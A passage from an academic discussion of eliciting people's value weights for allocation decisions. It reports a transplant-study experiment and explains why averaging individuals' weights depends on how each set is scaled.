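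The 26 participants who finished needed about 40 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. Each then answered ten more as a check. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% if we leave out the pairs that participants called too close to call. Many of the misses were near ties. Counting a prediction as correct if it was off by no more than 0.1, on a scale where each goal runs from 0 to 1, raises the figure to 91.2%. Language models that also read participants' written explanations did no better than the simple weighted sum.

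These figures may make the method look better than it is, because Zilberstein and colleagues recruited from academic communities and excluded people who gave up, on average after about eight questions. Participants also disagreed a great deal. Their weights on waiting-list survival averaged 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.20.

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights to get one policy, which raises the problem of units again, this time for the weights themselves. A person's answers determine only the ratios between weights, so each set needs a scale before averaging. Suppose one judge thinks that a unit of Ana's loss matters three times as much as a unit of Ben's, and another thinks they matter equally. If each judge's weights add up to 1, as in the transplant study, the average weight on Ana's loss is 1.67 times the average weight on Ben's. The ratio is 1.5 if we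 instead set each judge's weight on Ana's loss to 1, and 2 if we set the weight on Ben's loss to 1. Sen remarks that if comparisons between people are a matter of opinion, combining the opinions looks like another social choice problem.

Weights on people may also be harder to elicit than weights on goals. Bystanders have a reason to favor themselves, and an outsider may know little about what Ana or Carla stands to lose. The choice between X and Y under the standard deviation has a margin of only 5%, so it would depend on whom the robot asked if outsiders disagree as much as the participants in the transplant study did. The same disagreement probably wouldn't change the choice between Ben and fifty people like Ana.
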